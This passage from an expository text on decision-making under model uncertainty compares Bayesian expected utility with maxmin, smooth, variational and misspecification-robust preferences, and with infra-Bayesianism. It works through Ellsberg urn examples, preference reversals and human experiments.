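A Bayesian would weight those five reward models by their credibility, average their scores and choose the response with the highest average. On this view, an agent that gives extra weight to the high scores out of optimism, or to the low scores out of pessimism, makes a mistake, however little it knows.

### The Bayesian objection

Uncertainty about models is still uncertainty, so it belongs in the prior. If the agent gives each model θ a weight $\mu(\theta)$, the chance of an outcome is the weighted average

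$$Q(y)=\sum_\theta\mu(\theta)\,Q_\theta(y)$$

The expected utility of a single choice depends only on averages over the agent's models. An agent that knows less spreads its probability over more models and then maximises expected utility as usual.

Such an agent can still behave cautiously. Sims, in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, considers a policymaker who wants to produce an effect $y$ with an instrument $x$, when each unit of $x$ has an uncertain effect with mean $\bar a$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If losses are quadratic, the best setting is

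$$x=\frac{\bar a}{\bar a^2+\sigma^2}\,y$$

If the effect per unit of policy $x$ has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25, a policymaker who wants a total effect of 1 sets $x$ to 0.8, because a stronger policy would also increase the uncertainty. The policymaker arrives at this caution by averaging over the possible effects, without imagining an adversary. Shrinkage, the Bayesian remedy for the optimizer's curse, does not require one either.

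A theorem also supports the objection. In 1954 Savage proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms acts as if it had one prior and maximised expected utility. Anyone who departs from expected utility must therefore reject an axiom, usually the sure-thing principle. Suppose two insurance policies pay the same after a flood and differ only in what they pay after a fire. According to the principle, the choice between them should not depend on how much they both pay after a flood. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) point out in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that Savage used the name for an informal idea about dominance, which motivated the formal axiom now usually called by that name.

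Sims adds that an agent can lose money for certain if it applies a worst-case rule afresh to each choice. The agent with β = −0.1 values a 10-or-0 gamble and its opposite at 3.80 each. Owning both guarantees it 10, but if it values them separately, it will sell each for 4 and end up with 8. An agent that values its holdings together refuses the first sale, so the loss comes from combining the rule with separate evaluation. An ordinary risk-averse agent that evaluates its bets separately can lose money in the same way.

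Another argument against departing from expected utility is that, under fairly general conditions, the policy with the best worst case also maximizes expected utility for some prior. The agent could adopt that prior if it is reasonable, and has no reason to act on it if it is absurd. In *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, Kuester and Wieland (2005) examined which prior would justify the worst-case policy across four economic models used at the European Central Bank. Insuring fully against the worst model reduced expected performance only moderately, but the prior that would justify doing so put most of its weight on the model with the highest losses.

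The usual reply is that the agent may have no basis for a prior. In 2009 Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler argued that it can be more rational to admit this than to pretend otherwise. A prior makes an agent's choices consistent with each other even if the agent picked it arbitrarily, but it does not make them well founded. Ortega and colleagues write that people who notice they are violating expected utility theory feel strongly compelled to revise their choice, but many of Ellsberg's respondents, including Savage, did not feel this way.

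### What each alternative gives up

Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed the best-known alternative in 1989. Their agent has a set $C$ of priors and values each action by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives:

$$V=\min_{P\in C}\mathbb{E}_P[U]$$

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the maxmin expected utility rule in a setting where actions can lead to lotteries with known odds. Expected utility theory requires that mixing two actions with the same third one, in the same proportions, never reverses a preference. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only if the third action gives the same lottery whatever happens. They also assume that a mixture of two equally good actions is at least as good as either, which allows the agent to prefer hedging. An agent who meets these conditions can violate the sure-thing principle.

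Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, keep a single set of weights over models but add a second curved function φ:

$$V=\sum_\theta\mu(\theta)\,\varphi\bigl(\mathbb{E}_\theta[U]\bigr)$$

If φ is concave, the agent dislikes actions whose expected utility differs between models. If φ is exponential, the formula ranks actions the same way as tilting over models. The agent violates the sure-thing principle only when it is unsure which probabilities apply. It also does not reduce its uncertainty about the model and its uncertainty about the outcome given the model to a single set of probabilities.

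The smooth model has an advantage over the worst-case rule because it separates what the agent knows (μ) from its attitude toward not knowing more (φ). In Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst-case model, a larger set of priors could mean either less information or greater caution. Denti and Pomatto (2022) derived the smooth model from an axiom that weakens both the sure-thing principle and the mixing requirement. They studied the special case in which the agent believes that enough data would reveal the true model.

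Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, cover a much wider class with

$$V=\min_P\bigl[\mathbb{E}_P[U]+c(P)\bigr]$$

The penalty $c$ can take many forms. A penalty that is zero inside a set and infinite outside it gives Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent, and one proportional to the KL divergence from a reference model gives Hansen and Sargent's. With these variational preferences, the agent's choices can depend on the size of the stakes. With a KL penalty and β = −0.1, the agent turns down the 10-or-0 gamble for a sure 4.5, but it prefers a gamble on 1 or 0, which it values at 0.49, to a sure 0.45.

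In *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, Strzalecki (2011) adds the sure-thing principle back to the axioms for variational preferences and shows that KL divergence is the only penalty in this family that keeps the principle. The agent instead gives up the equal treatment of known and unknown odds.

| Theory | Value of an action | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Gilboa and Schmeidler | Lowest expected utility over a set of priors | The sure-thing principle |
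| Klibanoff and colleagues | Average of a curved function of each model's expected utility | The sure-thing principle when the model is in doubt, and the reduction of two-stage odds |
| Maccheroni and colleagues | Lowest sum of expected utility and a penalty | The sure-thing principle in general, and indifference to the size of the stakes |
| Strzalecki | The same, with a KL penalty | Equal treatment of known and unknown odds |

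### Separating doubt from ordinary risk aversion

If an agent follows the sure-thing principle when choosing among bets with unknown odds, an observer can't tell from those choices whether the agent doubts the odds or is simply risk averse. Strzalecki separates the two by adding bets with known odds, which the agent values without the extra caution caused by doubt.

Suppose a bet pays 100 dollars if a ball drawn from an urn is the colour a person bets on. The person values the bet at 45 dollars when the urn holds 50 balls of each of two colours and at 40 dollars when the proportions are unknown, and has no preference between the colours. The first value determines the curvature of the person's ordinary utility function. If that function is exponential, with a utility of 0 for losing and 1 for winning, 45 dollars has a utility of 0.50 and 40 dollars a utility of 0.45. The second value then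 gives β ≈ −0.41.

A discount for ignorance should shrink as the person gathers data, which provides another test. If the person draws many balls from the unknown urn, replacing each one, and still values it below the known urn, β was not measuring a lack of information.

### The three-colour urn

Hedging looks less reasonable when the agent learns something halfway through a decision. In another of Ellsberg's examples, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A winning bet pays 10. Most people prefer betting on red to betting on black, and prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". These choices violate the sure-thing principle, because the second pair of bets just adds the same payout on yellow to both bets in the first pair.

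A worst-case agent makes the same choices. It knows that 60 of the 90 balls are black or yellow, so it values the bet on "black or yellow" at 6.67. It values "red or yellow" at only 3.33, because there may be no yellow balls. The agent then draws a ball, learns that it is not yellow, and updates every prior by Bayes' rule. The chance that the ball is black could be anything from 0 to two thirds, so "black or yellow" is now worth 0. The chance that it is red is at least one third, so "red or yellow" is worth 3.33, and the agent wants to switch.

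If the agent had learned that the ball was yellow, it would also have wanted to switch for a payment of a penny, since both bets then pay 10. So the agent starts by preferring one bet, even though it will give that bet up for a small payment whatever it learns.

Less extreme agents can reverse too. The next table includes one that tilts over models, starting from equal weights on the 61 possible compositions:

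| Agent | "Black or yellow" | "Red or yellow" | "Black or yellow" after learning "not yellow" | "Red or yellow" after learning "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 6.67 | 6.67 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Tilting over models, β = −0.2 | 6.67 | 6.29 | 4.71 | 4.78 |
| Worst case | 6.67 | 3.33 | 0 | 3.33 |

An agent that applies the KL penalty to the colours themselves obeys the sure-thing principle, so it never reverses its preference and cannot make the majority's choices with this urn.

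A reversal can lead to a sure loss. Suppose the agent can take "red or yellow" for free, or pay 0.1 for "black or yellow" with a right to swap after learning whether the ball is yellow. If it doesn't foresee its change of mind, it pays. If the ball isn't yellow, it then swaps, so it has paid 0.1 for "red or yellow", which it could have had for free.

### Three repairs and their price

Siniscalchi explains in *Two out of three ain't bad* that a theory that allows violations of the sure-thing principle cannot fully have all three of the properties we might want. The first is that the theory allows any attitude to ambiguity. The second is dynamic consistency, which means that the agent carries out the plan it made at the start. The third is consequentialism, which means that the agent's choices depend only on what can still happen.

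An agent that gives up dynamic consistency but foresees its own reversals chooses the best plan that it will follow, so it never pays the useless fee. But it refuses a free offer to learn whether the ball is yellow. The information would make it switch from "black or yellow", worth 6.67, to "red or yellow", worth 3.33, so it would pay up to 3.33 to avoid being told.

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff instead make the agent update in whatever way keeps its original plan optimal. In the urn, an agent that planned to bet on "black or yellow" discards every prior that puts the average number of black balls below 15. After it learns that the ball is not yellow, the worst-case chances of red and black are both one third, so it has no reason to switch. An agent with a different plan would keep those priors even after learning the same thing.

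Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, show that this can make an agent's choice depend on a sunk cost. Suppose the agent can pay a fee to receive 10 if a ball is yellow, and will bet on red or black if it learns that the ball is not yellow. It pays the fee if the fee is 3 and later bets on black, but doesn't pay if the fee is 4 and later bets on red. Once the agent knows the ball is not yellow, the two situations differ only in money already spent.

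The last repair enlarges the set of priors until every conditional probability in it can combine with every chance of the event. Robust planners need this property, called rectangularity, and Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that it rules out reversals. In the urn, however, the enlarged set allows a chance of red anywhere from one ninth to 1, although the agent knows that a third of the balls are red. "Black or yellow" is then worth 0 from the start. The agent is too cautious, like the cyclist who planned for a headwind in both directions, and it avoids changing its mind only by giving up the preference that the theory set out to explain.

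| Repair | What the agent does in the urn | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeing reversals | Refuses to learn whether the ball is yellow | It may pay to avoid information |
| Updating to fit the plan | Keeps "black or yellow" | Its beliefs depend on its plans |
| Rectangular priors | Chooses "red or yellow" throughout | It ignores the known number of red balls |

### Whether these prices are too high

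In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that these problems show the original preferences were irrational. They call a choice rational if the agent would not regret it after someone explained its consequences. They think a statistician who pays to avoid data should be embarrassed. They accept that a smoker may sensibly throw away cigarettes to resist a later urge, but they argue that an agent builds its own model of uncertainty and can change it if it dislikes the results.

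Siniscalchi accepts the test but denies that everyone would fail it, because an agent that disliked its model's advice after reflection would already have dropped the model. He also argues that an agent refuses the information because staying ignorant lets it keep to its plan, not because it dislikes information.

He supports this with a modified example. Without information, the agent must choose between "red or yellow", worth 3.33, and "black", worth 0. If it could learn whether the ball is yellow and commit to a plan in advance, it could bet on yellow when the ball is yellow and on black otherwise. That plan is worth 6.67, so the information adds 3.33. If the agent can't commit in advance, it will bet on red when the ball is not yellow, and the information adds nothing.

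This reply succeeds for agents that can commit. A robot that runs a policy fixed during training cannot reconsider later, so it does not need to refuse information. But it has to accept that its choices depend on payoffs it can no longer receive, as in the sunk-cost example. Siniscalchi himself has misgivings about this dependence. An agent that can neither commit nor accept it has a stronger reason to remain Bayesian.

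In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) concedes that existing theories fail to justify Ellsberg's choices as rational. He proposes that a rational agent should aim for robustness rather than try to avoid ambiguity. Whether a choice is robust depends on the other options available, so an agent that seeks robustness may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. Nehring thus defends hedging but gives up the idea that each option has a fixed discount for ambiguity.

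Al-Najjar and Weinstein also offer an explanation of why the choices feel right. In ordinary life, people who offer bets often know more or can influence the odds, so caution makes sense. People carry this habit into laboratories, where nobody can change the urn. On this account, a negative β is sensible against a real opponent but a mistake when there is no opponent. But an agent ignorant enough to hedge may not know which situation it is in.

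### Hedging against the wrong thing

Sims's more practical complaint is that economists used worst-case methods to study errors in the coefficients of simplified models while taking for granted much larger assumptions, such as those about whether inflation affects output in the long run or whether an economy can fall into a deflationary spiral. An agent that has hedged carefully against small errors may pay less attention to large ones.

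His quadratic example shows how this happens. Suppose the desired effect averages 10 and is 11 today, and the effect per unit of policy has the same mean of 1 and variance of 0.25 as before. The best policy is 0.8 × 11 = 8.8. But economists often model departures from a normal level, here 10. A policymaker who applies the factor of 0.8 only to the departure sets policy at 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 10.8. This looks cautious but leaves out most of the effect of uncertainty.

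Sims still thinks worst-case calculations are useful for discovering priors that a decision-maker had not considered. Kuester and Wieland use them in this spirit, and they compare four complete models instead of small changes to one. Sims's complaint is therefore about how economists chose their alternatives, and it would apply equally to a Bayesian whose prior covered only the coefficients.

### When every hypothesis is false

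The Bayesian argument is weakest when the agent cannot represent the true model of the world. A prior that gives the true model some weight will usually lead to good predictions after enough data. But the world contains other agents and the agent itself, so a complete model may be too large for the agent to represent. Savage recognised a version of this problem. He thought it ridiculous to ask anyone to plan in advance for every decision of a lifetime, and meant his theory for "small worlds", where an agent can list the relevant possibilities.

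For example, an agent might believe that a fair coin's chance of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6, and give both equal weight. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds wander at random. After 10,000 tosses, the agent will be at least 1,000 to 1 in favour of one of its two false hypotheses about 86% of the time. If it favours 0.6, it will pay 0.55 for a bet that returns 1 on heads, and lose an average of 0.05 per bet.

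Some Bayesian guarantees still hold. For any sequence of flips, the total logarithmic loss of the agent's predictions exceeds that of its better hypothesis by at most 0.69 nats. But both hypotheses are bad, so predicting almost as well as the better one doesn't help much. Under the worst-case rule, an agent with the same two hypotheses values either bet at 0.4, so it refuses to pay 0.55.

A Bayesian can answer that the prior was poor. With equal weight on every chance from 0 to 1, the agent would soon have found the right value. It could also have checked how well its model fit the data, because a frequency near 0.5 is about 20 standard errors from 0.6 after that many tosses. Both remedies work for a coin, but they help less when nobody knows how to describe what is missing from the model, or when one bad decision comes before the data arrive.

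Misspecification can also mislead a Bayesian when one of the hypotheses gives the right answer to the question of interest. In 2017 Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen fitted polynomials to data whose true average was a flat line. The models included the flat line but wrongly assumed that the noise was equally strong everywhere, when about half of the data points had none. The standard Bayesian method gave more weight to complicated curves and predicted badly. A mixture of many curves could imitate the uneven noise better than any single model in the set, so the data seemed to support curves that were individually poor.

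Their remedy is to learn more slowly. They raise the likelihood to a power η below 1:

$$P(\theta\,|\,\text{data})\propto\mu(\theta)\,P(\text{data}\,|\,\theta)^{\eta}$$

This is again a tilted distribution, with the prior as reference, the log-likelihood as utility and η as the inverse temperature. It reduces to the Bayesian posterior at η = 1, and the agent learns nothing from the data at η = 0. The paper's algorithm chooses η by testing predictions on the data as they arrive, and it removed most of the problems in these examples.

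An agent who adopts this remedy departs from Bayes' rule but can still maximise expected utility with the resulting beliefs, and need not become pessimistic. So the failure of Bayesian inference is a reason to distrust its conclusions, but it does not settle whether the agent should assume the worst.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 for agents that are too small to model their whole environment. An ordinary hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might see. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe one regularity and leave the rest open. For example, it might require every second digit in a sequence to repeat the digit before it and allow the other digits to be anything. The agent values each policy by its worst case within the set, and it can have a prior over many such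 hypotheses.

The truth then has to satisfy only one of these partial descriptions. An agent that bets on the repeated digits and declines the other bets will win every bet it makes, however complicated the source of the remaining digits. An ordinary Bayesian could do as well by treating the other digits as coin tosses, but it could lose if an opponent predicted its bets and then chose those digits. The infra-Bayesian's guarantee covers that case.

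Infra-Bayesian updating also prevents the preference reversal in the three-colour urn. When the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, it keeps a record of what it would have received if the ball had been yellow, weighted by the probability each prior gave to yellow. It therefore still values "black or yellow" at 6.67 and "red or yellow" at 3.33. In Siniscalchi's terms, the agent keeps dynamic consistency and gives up consequentialism. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's objection about sunk costs applies in full. Kosoy and Appel accept this dependence on unrealised events because an agent whose plans others can predict may do better by sticking to them.

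The guarantee is only as good as the worst case that the hypothesis allows. If the unexplained part of the world is more favorable than that, the agent may never take advantage of it. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) proved upper bounds on how much an agent loses while learning such hypotheses, for certain classes of bandit. These bounds measure the loss against the value of a game with an adversary, which can be far below the reward the agent could have obtained. They also require one of the hypotheses to be true.

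### Adding a penalty for misspecification

Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen, Maccheroni and Marinacci start with a set $M$ of models that a decision-maker takes seriously, then allow that all of them may be false. They derived from axioms a rule that penalises an alternative by its distance from the nearest model in the set:

$$V=\min_P\left[\mathbb{E}_P[U]-\frac{1}{\beta}\min_{Q\in M}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)\right]$$

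With β close to zero, the agent trusts that one of its models is true and uses the worst of them. A more negative β means the agent is more afraid that none of them is true. In the coin example, a bet on heads is worth 0.4 under one model and 0.6 under the other. The agent values it at 0.40 if it trusts the set and at 0.29 if β is −1. The lower value would protect the agent even if the true chance of heads were 0.3, which is lower than in either model. Like any KL penalty, the rule gives no protection against an outcome that every model excludes, such as the coin landing on its edge.

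The formula doesn't specify how much the agent should fear that its models are wrong. Giacomo Lanzani, in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, lets this fear depend on how well the models have explained past data. It declines if one of them fits well and grows if all of them fit badly. Depending on how quickly the agent becomes dissatisfied with its models, its behaviour can approach expected utility, the KL rule or the worst case. This gives ignorance a role that it lacks when β is fixed. The coin tosses would supply about 200 nats of evidence against both hypotheses, which would make the agent cautious.

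Like detection-error probabilities, this approach relies on past data, so it misses errors that have not yet shown up in that data. An agent that becomes less cautious whenever its predictions succeed will be most confident just before such an error appears.

### How people choose under uncertainty

Experiments can show whether these models describe human choices, but an accurate description would not make the choices right. Arne Nagengast, Daniel Braun and Daniel Wolpert (2010) asked people to steer a virtual ball towards a target while random disturbances pushed it. Participants lost points for effort and for missing the target. As the disturbances grew, participants changed their steering as a risk-averse controller would, whereas a controller maximising only average points would have kept the same strategy.

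In a second study in 2011, the same researchers offered a choice between a movement that took a fixed effort and one whose effort could be higher or lower. They varied the average effort of the uncertain movement until each person chose it half the time. Most participants' choices depended on the variance, with some accepting extra effort to avoid it and others to get it. People could learn the odds in both studies, so the results are about risk and provide little evidence about ignorance.

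*Decision-Making under Bounded Rationality and Model Uncertainty* (Grau Moya, 2016) describes three experiments designed to involve model uncertainty. In the first, people estimated a target's position from blurred feedback, and some responses carried larger penalties than others. When the feedback was poor, their answers shifted towards the responses with smaller penalties by more than Bayesian averaging would predict. In another, people played a game against a computer, feeling their payoffs as forces resisting their hand. The best payoff required both sides to cooperate. People cooperated more or less depending on whether the computer's model of its partner was optimistic or pessimistic.

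The remaining experiment compared bets on urns with an equivalent task of hitting partly hidden targets. Choices depended much more on the display than on whether people made them by betting or by moving. The same people tended to avoid ambiguity when they saw samples from an urn and to seek it when they saw partly covered bars. The information-theoretic model could fit their choices within each display, with caution or boldness growing as the display hid more. But β had to have a different sign for each display, even though participants were equally ignorant in both.
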